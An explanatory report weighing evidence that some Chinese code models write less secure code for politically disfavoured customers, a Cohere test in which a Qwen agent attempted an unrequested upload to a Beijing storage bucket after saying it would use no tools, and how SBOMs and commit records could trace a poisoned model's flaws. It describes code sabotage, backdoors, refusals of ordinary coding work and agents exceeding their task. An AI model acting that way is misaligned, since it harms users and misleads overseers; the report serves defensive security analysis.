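### DeepSeek-R1 and customers in Tibet

The American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added short phrases, irrelevant to the tasks, to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). In one version, they told the model it was generating code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

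CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) used 121 versions of the system prompt. The researchers sent each version with all 50 tasks, five times each, for 30,250 prompts. Another language model rated the security of the answers. Compared with a person's ratings of 85 of those answers, the model was 91% accurate in judging which code was vulnerable.

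R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when no phrase was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company describes this 43% relative increase as "almost 50%".

Each version of the prompt had only 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 at the baseline. If the baseline also had 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is

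√(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 3.8 percentage points,

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. The gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors (*z* ≈ 2.2). If the phrase had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time.

That would be fair evidence from a test of only one phrase, but CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, three of them with worse code. The worst of the 120 would probably reach 25% or 26% vulnerable answers by chance. After a standard correction for 120 comparisons, a version would need about 33% to count as significant.

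The comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Old or careless code may be common in industrial control. A better baseline would mention an industrial control system without a location, but CrowdStrike doesn't give that figure.

CrowdStrike's broader claim may be better supported than its best-known number. The company found that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. Each appeared with several kinds of customer. If the 121 versions were spread evenly over the nine settings for place or group, each setting would have more than 3,000 answers, and even a gap of four percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. But the company doesn't report the combined rate for each setting, name its statistical test or mention a correction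 for multiple comparisons.

The rating method could also affect the results. If the judge made the same mistakes for every customer, the errors would tend to hide a real gap. But an app for a Uyghur group may well contain the word "Uyghur", which could affect the judge's ratings just as it might affect R1's code.

Some individual examples were much worse than the averages. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code that had passwords in plain view and wasn't valid PHP, the language requested. For a Uyghur community website, it built a working app that didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the Uyghur website request several times and found severe flaws every time, while the same kind of site for a football fan club had milder flaws.

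R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, noted that the group was sensitive, and then replied that it couldn't help. Western models almost always wrote the code. But CrowdStrike doesn't report how the phrases affected the security of the Western models' code, so its results don't show whether the weaker code is specific to DeepSeek.

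### Five models and a US government customer

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government.

The changes behind that statement are very uneven. Compared with a prompt that named no customer, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and that of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%.

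The "three of four" therefore include a model whose score rose by 5%. If the customer made no difference and each score were equally likely to go up or down, there would be a 31% chance that at least three of the four would rise. The 20% rise is about as large as the fall in Claude's score, so it could also be ordinary variation. Only Qwen's result is large enough to suggest much by itself.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many programs were scored. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the company scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customer descriptions, that would be seven or eight programs for each combination. The comparison for US agencies probably had more, because Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but the company doesn't report the number or a margin of error.

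Refusals can also distort the comparison. If a model refuses many requests for one customer and few for another, the programs left to score may come from different tasks.

The appendix lists several useful controls, including a Chinese government agency, a football fan club and a restaurant, but doesn't give their vulnerability scores. Without those scores, it isn't clear whether Qwen wrote worse code for the US government in particular, for any government, or for anyone whose business the prompt named.

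Some runs used longer descriptions of the user, which differed in more than nationality. The US defence contractor's description included rigorous security reviews and named several standards, while the neutral one didn't include anything about security. A model that follows instructions should write safer code for that contractor. That difference couldn't explain Qwen's increase, but it might explain Claude's improvement if the comparison included those runs.

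The evidence of political training is more direct. Booz Allen wrote pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia, such as requests for tools to detect each country's hackers. The company's chart shows that no model refused more than 80% of the China-related requests on average, which contradicts the company's statement in the appendix that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". Still, several of the models cited Chinese restrictions when they refused.

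In one case, MiniMax's reasoning cited a rule against military work, but the model wrote the code anyway. The program tried to load six packages that don't exist and had more scanner warnings than any other MiniMax result in that group of tests. This is one example, but nonexistent packages would be a poor way to hide a flaw because they would stop the program from working.

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the generated code and had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally.

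### The same app for different customers

In the third and simplest test, Hirundo, a company that changes the behaviour of finished models, asked the 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder to build a web service where users could store secrets. Hirundo then ran the resulting apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of code security. A successful attack on a running app is better evidence of a flaw than another model's assessment of the code.

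*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had the model build 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for two neutral prompts. An app for the US contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable than one for the Chinese contractor. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets.

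Those percentages are relative. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) gives the absolute rates as 70% for the US contractor and 59% for the Chinese one. Uren calls the difference statistically significant but notes that the model's best result was also poor. Anyone using this code would need other checks, whichever country they worked in.

With 190 apps each, the rates correspond to about 133 and 112 hackable apps. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so *z* is about 2.2 and a gap that large would occur by chance about 2.4% of the time. But Hirundo reported three gaps, and a standard correction for three comparisons lowers the threshold from 5% to 1.7%, so the result is not statistically significant after the correction. The data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from about 1 to about 21 percentage points.

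Correcting for three comparisons may also not be enough. Hirundo measured two kinds of failure across four kinds of customer, which gives 12 possible pairwise comparisons. The three gaps in its summary don't all use the same measure or the same comparison group.

The third gap comes from prompts that also asked for secure code. In those runs, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than the neutral ones. There were only 70 contractor apps and 140 neutral ones, so the gap would not pass even the uncorrected threshold unless more than about half of the neutral apps were hackable.

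| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the main result | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder |
| Customer | Industrial control system in Tibet | US federal agency | US defence contractor |
| Compared with | No customer named | No customer named | Chinese defence contractor |
| How the company found flaws | Ratings by a language model | Several methods, combined into a score | Working attacks on running apps |
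| Outputs for each customer | 250 | Not reported | 190 |
| Result | 27.2% against 19% | Score 130% higher | 70% against 59% |
| *z* | About 2.2 | Not enough data | About 2.2 |

Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that all three gaps disappeared. Luria presents this as proof that the weakness was in the weights and that Hirundo's product removes it.

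The first part adds little. Hirundo ran the model itself, so any consistent response to a customer's name had to come from the weights. The second part needs a different test, of whether the gap changed between the two models. Even if an 11-point gap fell to zero, the change would have a standard error of about seven points, giving a *z* of 1.6. Hirundo also needed a third model, retrained a similar amount on an unrelated subject, to show that any change came from removing the political content rather than from retraining in general.

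Anyone can repeat this test, because both the original and the altered model can be downloaded. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of this size, a researcher who chose the three comparisons in advance would need about 400 apps per customer. They would need more if the true gap is smaller than the one Hirundo found, which is common with results near the significance threshold.

### Chance, the prompt, politics or sabotage

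Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out, because gaps caused by chance should shrink or vanish when someone repeats the tests. Three companies found differences in the same general direction, which makes chance alone less likely, although companies are less likely to publish a test that found nothing. CrowdStrike reports, without giving figures, that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases.

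A real difference could also come from the prompt, if its words are associated with weaker code in the training data. Code for community groups may be written by amateurs, and code for power stations may be decades old. If this is the cause, Western models should show similar gaps, and a similar gap should appear when Tibet is replaced in the prompt with another remote region that isn't politically sensitive in China.

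CrowdStrike prefers a third explanation, that the weaker code is a side effect of training R1 to comply with Chinese rules. These rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained its model to avoid or criticise certain groups. CrowdStrike suggests that the model learned to associate these groups with something negative and then behaved badly when they appeared in prompts, which would be an example of "emergent misalignment". The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code.

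That term comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model seemed to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as the code.

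CrowdStrike suggests an effect in the opposite direction, from political training to insecure code. The 2025 experiment makes it more plausible that training on one subject can affect another, but it doesn't show that political training produces security flaws. Researchers could test this by giving a model only the political training and comparing the security of its code before and after.

A side effect of political training would probably affect more than security, so the same customers might also get worse arithmetic, clumsier translations or programs that don't run. R1's invalid PHP and MiniMax's nonexistent packages fit this pattern. The effect should also be strongest for subjects a model refuses to discuss, so this explanation fits Tibet and Hong Kong better than a US defence contractor, whose business isn't a forbidden subject in the same way.

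Sabotage would probably look different from the results for R1 and Qwen3-Coder. An attacker wants code that works, so that the customer accepts it, but that has a flaw the attacker can find and use. That flaw should be much more common in the target's code than in other customers' code. In the formatting experiment on a Qwen model, the trigger raised the rate of insecure code by an average of 68 percentage points, while the gaps were 8 points for R1 and 11 for Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder also left 59% of the Chinese contractor's apps open to attack, though a saboteur at Alibaba would presumably not have targeted that customer.

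A patient saboteur might accept a small effect because it's harder to prove. So a small effect doesn't rule out sabotage, but it makes sabotage less useful, because the attacker has to find the few extra flaws among the many that the model would have written anyway.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes help show whether its weaker code is accidental or deliberate. *Backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning* found that reasoning models with deliberately planted backdoors often pointed out the trigger's effect. One model's reasoning took the word "heyyy" to mean that the user wanted the worst possible option. That model still presented itself as helpful, whereas earlier work on general misalignment had found signs of a "toxic persona" inside the model. CrowdStrike quotes R1 calling Falun Gong sensitive, but quotes no passage in which R1 decides to write worse code. This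 is only weak evidence against a planted backdoor, because a backdoored model can also write innocent-looking reasoning.

Hirundo's repair, if it holds up, would also suggest that the weaker code is a side effect of the model's political training. A separately trained coding backdoor would have no obvious reason to vanish when Hirundo removed political opinions. But many kinds of retraining can weaken a backdoor, so some doubt would remain.

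Luria describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made. To prove sabotage, an investigator would need evidence about the people who trained the model, such as insecure examples someone was told to add, a record of who changed the data, or a witness.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that one of Alibaba's newest Qwen models tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test. The incident involved the model's action as an agent rather than the quality of its code.

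The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket (a named container for files) on Alibaba's cloud service. It had just written in its reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection.

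In *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, Franzen (2026) notes that the upload contained none of the information the agent had gathered. VentureBeat, which published the article, queried the bucket and got a response that it didn't exist. The bucket may have existed earlier, but there's no evidence that anyone was waiting to collect files there. Alibaba hadn't answered VentureBeat's request for comment when the article appeared.

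Franzen collected several innocent explanations for the upload. The task was about downloads made with curl, a common transfer program, and the agent used the same program. It might have been generating network activity to check how it appeared in the logs. Adam Karvonen, an AI safety researcher, guessed that the behaviour was left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in test environments on its own cloud, the training could have included many harmless uploads to Alibaba's servers. But Franzen also noted that the task asked for a detection rule and didn't require an upload.

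KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the model also invented an earlier conversation. That looks more like confusion than espionage, but it means a company can't rely on an agent's stated plans and has to check the commands the agent issues.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and repeating the same prompt produced a normal detection rule. The researchers then had the model complete the beginning of its own command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the command targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When the researchers added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%.

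That jump is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who has typed a download command and the option for saving the file will nearly always type an address next. The tests gave the model the start of a network command and measured how it finished the command. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such steering.

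A few days later, the Israeli security company Check Point examined the upload's destination. Its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times, keeping everything up to the test string and letting the model choose where to send it. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the replies contained 52 different host names, some of them invalid or apparently local.

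With 52 different names in 64 replays, the most common one appeared at most 13 times, or about 20%. An agent with a backdoor for sending files to one address should have repeated that address much more often, since the replays included everything that might have triggered it. Check Point's result is therefore evidence against a fixed destination. In another test, swapping the names of two download programs earlier in the text changed how often the model wrote a network command, which suggests that small details of the context influence its output.

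Neither company's replays show how often the agent starts an upload by itself because, as Wes points out, they begin after the agent has decided to use a tool. To measure that decision, a tester would have to start from the original task and wait to see whether the agent starts an upload.

If the behaviour occurs with probability *q* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A company that tried the model 1,000 times before adopting it would have a 1% chance. Yet Cohere points out that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could produce up to 100 cases in that week.

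Cohere's rate is uncertain because Cohere released the record of only one such attempt. If that was one event in 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 18,000 to one in four million. Cohere also published no results for other models. Showing that Qwen makes such attempts twice as often as a competitor, in two of every 100,000 calls rather than one, would take more than two million runs of each model.

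After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released its records and a script for repeating the tests. One early sceptic who read the records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that the company's own models had also developed strange behaviours in training, and that "it's really hard to assign intention or motivation". Cohere sells competing models to governments, so it had little commercial reason to offer that comparison.

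Restricting the agent's network access would stop such an upload whether it came from sabotage or confusion.

### Choosing models by country

Based on its tests, Booz Allen wants the United States to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default from government work and critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It would also require contractors to remove these models from the tools they use to write software. In November 2026, the chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models also recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products in October.

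Booz Allen compares the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. American network operators bought their cheap equipment for years, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. Booz Allen also argues that a ban would be reciprocal, because China doesn't approve American models for use there.

The best argument for such a ban is that testing is limited. A buyer can't try every possible trigger, and even a behaviour that needs no trigger may take 300,000 runs to appear. So the buyer has to trust the developer to some extent, and may reasonably trust a company less if a rival government can pressure it. The Huawei comparison only partly supports this. A downloaded model doesn't receive instructions from its maker unless its user connects it to something, and the user can keep the same file for years. But the code it has written is harder to remove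 than equipment.

Buyers can't judge how secure a model's code will be from its country of origin. The country determines which laws the developer had to follow, and for a Chinese model that makes some political training likely. But Booz Allen found no change in the security of code from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, when the customer was a US agency. A ban on Chinese models based on this study would exclude Kimi because of how Qwen behaved.

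A model's country of origin also doesn't show whether someone tampered with a particular copy. A ban on Chinese models would protect against a Chinese developer that planted a backdoor in its own product, but not against poisoned public repositories or an altered copy of an American model.

Many models have no single country of origin. The smaller version of R1 that CrowdStrike tested began as Meta's Llama, an American model, and was then trained on DeepSeek's answers, but it showed the same biases. Hirundo's repaired Qwen is a Chinese model that another company altered. Luria lists American products built on Chinese models, including a legal model from Harvey and one from Thomson Reuters, and Bot Mutiny cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. A rule about origin would have to specify whether it covers the starting weights, the later training data or the company that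 did the last round of training, and the buyer would need to know all three.

Zhang didn't ask for full regulation of open-weight models, despite Cohere's interest in the matter. He advised companies to treat them like any other program from the internet. Isolating a model is sensible when it runs as an agent that might send files somewhere, but isolation doesn't reveal flaws in the code it writes. A buyer worried about unequal treatment could have the model write the same app a few hundred times each for its own company and an invented one, then attack both sets to see whether its own apps are weaker.

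## What package audits and software bills of materials record

A company that only installs finished packages seldom knows which model, if any, wrote the code, so it can't test that model for unequal treatment and has to rely on checks of the package itself.

A hypothetical package called guestbook, which turns visitors' comments into web pages, can illustrate what those checks can find. A programmer on the project asked a poisoned model to write the function that builds the pages. The model wrote the unescaped template call, and a colleague approved the change, which gave guestbook a cross-site scripting flaw.

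### Six checks on one package

| Check | What it examines | Result for guestbook |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | Whether the file has changed since the maintainer signed it | Unchanged, with the maintainer's signature |
| SBOM | Which components the package contains | A correct list, including the template library |
| Lookup of known vulnerabilities | Whether anyone has published a warning about those components | Nothing, until someone reports the flaw |
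| Build provenance | Where the build ran and what source it used | The usual build service and the project's own source |
| Static analysis | Whether the code matches known patterns of weakness | Probably a cross-site scripting warning |
| Human or AI review | Whether a reader notices a mistake | Possibly the same flaw |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The maintainer signed guestbook with the flaw already in it, so its hash and signature both pass their checks.

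The vulnerability lookup searches a public database of reported flaws for the names and versions in the SBOM. The template library has no entry there and shouldn't have one, because its unescaped call works as documented and programs sometimes need it to insert web code they have produced themselves. The mistake is in how guestbook uses the call. If a researcher reports that mistake, the database will gain an entry for guestbook, and everyone whose SBOM lists guestbook can learn that they need an update.

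For build provenance, many projects follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to finished package. It has three build levels above zero:

- **Level 1:** A record of the build exists, but it may be unsigned and is easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
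- **Level 3:** The service also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing keys away from the project's own build steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

Guestbook could reach SLSA level 3 and still contain its flaw. SLSA defines source code as "the beginning of the supply chain" and doesn't trace anything further back. It also doesn't assess code quality, so a high level doesn't mean the programmers followed secure practices.

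The current version, 1.2, adds a separate track for source code, which covers how each change entered the project. For guestbook, this record would accurately show the programmer's account and the colleague's approval. The specification describes source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons". That is true of guestbook, but doubtful for a project that merges an agent's changes without anyone reading them.

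Of the checks in the table, only static analysis and review examine what the code does. Either could find the flaw, although CodeBreaker's disguised flaws got past scanners. A finding would include the file, line number and type of weakness, but would not identify a model or any other package.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Attackers have already published malware with valid build attestations. On June 1, 2026, the Miasma worm appeared in packages that Red Hat publishes on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence inside Red Hat npm Miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026) counts 32 packages and more than 90 malicious versions. Installing one of them ran a program that stole passwords and keys and tried to infect more packages. Microsoft describes the provenance signatures as authentic. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) counts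 96 versions, all with valid npm provenance.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that the attacker had taken over a GitHub account. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), the project's main branch, which holds the official version of the code, accepted only reviewed changes. The attacker avoided this review by creating temporary branches, one of which existed for about a second, and running builds from them. npm accepted the packages because it checked which project and build file they came from, but not which branch.

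Those attestations were genuine. They correctly recorded that the packages came from Red Hat's repository, and they named the temporary branches. A customer who checked only the repository would have found nothing wrong. BoostSecurity recommends also checking the branch and allowing publication only from a protected one. In its early analysis, BoostSecurity inferred from the attacker's success that the projects had no such restriction.

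Miasma also produced false records. When the worm republished packages that its victims maintained, it attached provenance that Microsoft calls forged.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) examines a related attack from three weeks earlier, in which 84 malicious package files from the TanStack project also had cryptographically valid attestations. npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2, although several reports had described these attestations as level 3. A level 3 build service would have blocked the attacker's route, which ran through files shared between separate builds. Level 3 would probably not have stopped Miasma, whose builds followed the attacker's instructions from the start.

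Public records showed that Miasma's packages came from unusual branches and that the TanStack packages came from failed builds. SLSA's maintainers estimate that an alert for packages published during failed builds would have caught the TanStack attack within minutes.

Guestbook's records contain nothing odd. Its flaw is on the main branch, a real colleague approved it and the build succeeded.

Miasma was also easier to remove from the registry. Microsoft could list the bad versions by name, npm withdrew them, and any company could search its own systems for them. The registry clean-up didn't remove the files the attacker had also planted on project branches. Those files ran when a developer opened the project in an editor or coding agent, but investigators could search for them by name too.

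### 180 flaws without a shared component

No such list would exist for a poisoned model's flaws. Suppose the model that wrote guestbook's function contributed to 100,000 packages. In 2% of them, it had to build pages from visitors' text, the task that the attacker targeted, and 10% of those met the trigger. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time, the number of flawed packages is

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 180.

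A search of SBOMs would quickly find all 180 packages if they had loaded the same bad dependency, but they come from unrelated projects. Many may use the same template library, but so do plenty of packages that call it safely, and withdrawing the library wouldn't repair the faulty code. Reporting the flaw in guestbook doesn't fix the other 179 packages.

A registry could find many of the flaws a poisoned model introduces by running static analysis on everything it holds, even without knowing their cause. This may well be the best response to flaws that scanners recognise, since users need them fixed more than they need to know where they came from. But the results would mix the poisoned model's flaws with everyone else's mistakes, and the model would keep producing new flaws.

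Knowing which model wrote the code would make the pattern visible. Suppose 5% of packages that do this task have the flaw through carelessness. Of the poisoned model's 2,000 relevant packages, 180 would have the flaw because of the attack, and about 90 of the 1,800 that didn't meet the trigger would have it through carelessness, for a total of 13.5%. Someone who checked 200 of these packages would find about 27 flawed ones instead of the expected 10, a gap of more than five standard errors.

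Without the model's name, the excess almost disappears. If the model were used on a tenth of the packages that do this task, the overall rate would be 5.85% rather than 5%. Nobody would notice the increase because they wouldn't know what rate to expect.

A high rate for one model wouldn't prove poisoning, but investigators would have a reason to test that model first.

### The 17 fields of an SBOM

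The SBOM would be the obvious place to record the model. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which sets out the fields every SBOM should contain, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component.

| Fields | What they would contain for guestbook |
|---|---|
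| SBOM Author, SBOM Author Signature | Whoever compiled the list, and their signature |
| SBOM Tool Name, SBOM Tool Version | The program that generated the list |
| SBOM Data Format Name, SBOM Data Format Version | The file format of the list |
| SBOM Version, SBOM Timestamp | Which edition of the list this is, and its date |
| SBOM Generation Context | Whether the author made the list before, during or after the build |
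| Component Name, Component Version, Component Identifiers | "guestbook", its version number and its database identifiers |
| Component Producer | The guestbook project |
| Component Hash Value, Component Hash Algorithm | The package's hash, and the method for computing it |
| Component License | The terms for using the package |
| Component Dependency Relationship | The template library and other components that guestbook needs |

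None of these fields records which model wrote the code, though some of their names could suggest otherwise. "SBOM Tool Name" records the program that generated the SBOM. If a coding agent wrote both guestbook's code and its SBOM, the agent might appear in that field, but only as the tool that generated the SBOM.

"Component Producer" names the organisation that created the component, which can give users a contact for security problems. CISA allows one organisation per component, so the project couldn't list the model's developer alongside itself. "Component Dependency Relationship" covers components that the software needs to run, and guestbook runs without the model.

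A footnote about copied code comes closer to covering model-written code. If a programmer pastes working code from another project, CISA considers it effectively a dependency, and the SBOM's author may list it as one. The agencies therefore accept that the origin of a few lines can matter even when no separate component ships with them. But the footnote applies to code from another project that the author can name, and code a model has just written usually has no such original.

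CISA also wants SBOM authors to say when they don't know or are withholding information, but only if a field requires that information. An SBOM without a model's name therefore counts as complete, and its readers have no sign that anything is missing.

That could falsely reassure companies. CISA says that if an SBOM doesn't list the component behind a newly reported vulnerability, its recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability doesn't affect them. Suppose a company uses one of the other 179 packages. It searches its SBOM for guestbook, doesn't find it and correctly concludes that guestbook's vulnerability doesn't affect it, but the package it uses has the same flaw, generated by the same model.

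A software maker can add to the 17 minimum fields, but customers who ask only for those fields won't learn which model wrote the code.

### Bills of materials for AI systems

CISA's document also applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published AI-specific fields in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. This voluntary list supplements the ordinary SBOM fields and divides 50 elements into seven clusters.

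| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, date and version of the SBOM |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, flows of data, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Name, producer, hash of the weights, earlier models it came from |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, contents, hash, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
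| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, time in service |

This list covers systems that contain a model, not ordinary software that someone wrote with one. Its examples of system components include "AI models included in the system", and its Models cluster covers models that the system uses. Suppose an online shop has a customer-service chatbot. The shop's AI SBOM would list the chatbot's model, but it has no element for recording which model wrote the checkout page. Guestbook contains no AI, so it wouldn't have an AI SBOM.

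The Infrastructure cluster covers software "specifically required to deliver and run an AI system". Although it mentions tools, it does not cover a code model, because the chatbot can run without the model that wrote its source code, just as guestbook can.

For each dataset, the working group asks for a record of the software that created or modified it and, if the data is synthetic, the methods that produced it. A model that generated training data could therefore appear in an AI SBOM, while a model that wrote the system's code would not. This difference has no obvious security reason, since either model could have put something harmful into the product without being part of it.

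An AI SBOM could still help a company choose a coding tool by identifying the tool's model, the companies that trained or fine-tuned it, and the earlier models it came from. A buyer could use the hash of the weights to check whether a download is the developer's official file. The hash of a dataset would be less useful against poisoning, because it would still match if the dataset already contained the poisoned files when its maintainer computed the hash.

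An AI SBOM can connect a dataset to a model, and an ordinary SBOM can connect a package to the products that include it, but neither connects a model to the packages it helped write. If investigators proved that the model that helped write guestbook was poisoned, they could use AI SBOMs to warn companies whose products contain that model, but they would have no similar way to find guestbook's users.

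### Why AI SBOMs have been slow to spread

The use of AI SBOMs is at an early stage, even for systems that contain a model. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) attribute this mainly to the lack of agreement on what an AI SBOM must include.

According to the memo, the G7 list can't serve as a baseline because it isn't mandatory. Some of its entries are also too vague. Two companies could describe their "security controls" so differently that no program could compare the answers. The original SBOM minimum of 2021 came out of an open process with software companies, security researchers and open-source developers, and the G7 list lacks that kind of foundation, according to the memo.

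Without a common standard, customers struggle to ask for useful information and toolmakers don't know what to build. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main SBOM formats, can already describe models and datasets, and some companies sell AI SBOM products, but the contents of AI SBOMs vary.

Another obstacle is that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets, so the most useful entries would often be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep those fields anyway and have suppliers mark the information as missing. They hope the visible gaps would pressure suppliers to disclose more.

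They propose starting with a short list of items that companies can already supply, such as names, versions, suppliers, licences and hashes. In the meantime, governments and customers could require companies to track what is in their AI products and to answer questions about it. A similar rule already exists for hardware: US government contractors have to certify that they don't use components from three Chinese companies.

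For poisoned code models, the equivalent question would be which of a company's products contain code that the model wrote. The memo is about components and does not include this question. A company could answer it reliably only if it had recorded which model wrote the code when it accepted the code.

### Recording which model wrote the code

Git, the system most projects use to track changes, can already store such a record in a trailer, a short labelled line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By" followed by a name. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that many agents add themselves as co-authors, a few appear as the main author, and some leave no mark.

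Some projects ask contributors to disclose AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites one project that requires contributors to say whether AI wrote all, most or only a little of a change. The study does not establish how many contributors comply with such rules.

Users can usually turn off the marks that coding tools add to commits. Claude Code lets them replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators disable its trailer, as Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so the number of marked commits can change even when who writes the code does not.

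Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, examined 14,300 GitHub commits and found that 29.5% explicitly credited an AI tool. The rate was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot, which suggests that a tool's settings matter more than its users' honesty. These figures are probably too high for AI-written code in general, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms, which excluded commits that never mention AI.

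*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) provides a better measure. It describes a repository of computer-checked mathematics whose 2,778 commits all came from language-model sessions. Only 788 of them (28.4%) carry an agent's name, and the rest carry human names. Early on, agents used whatever Git identity was already set up on the researchers' computers, and the team configured separate identities and commit trailers only later. This is only one project, but it shows how easily commit records can misstate authorship even when nobody is trying to hide it.

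Partial records could still help investigators detect an attack. Suppose records named the poisoned model for 28.4% of its 2,000 relevant packages, and that these packages were typical of the rest. An investigator would have about 570 packages to examine, more than enough to notice the unusual flaw rate. Cleaning up would be much harder, because a search for the model's name would find only about 51 of the 180 affected packages.

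Trailers are also imprecise. They apply to a whole commit, which may include code from both a person and a model. They may name only the tool, such as Cursor, which can run models from several companies.

If nobody recorded which model was used, one could try to recognise its work afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, covering five coding agents. They removed the agents' signatures and trained classifiers to distinguish agent commits from human ones. Given one commit of each kind, the best classifier rated the agent's commit as more likely to be agent-written 85.9% of the time.

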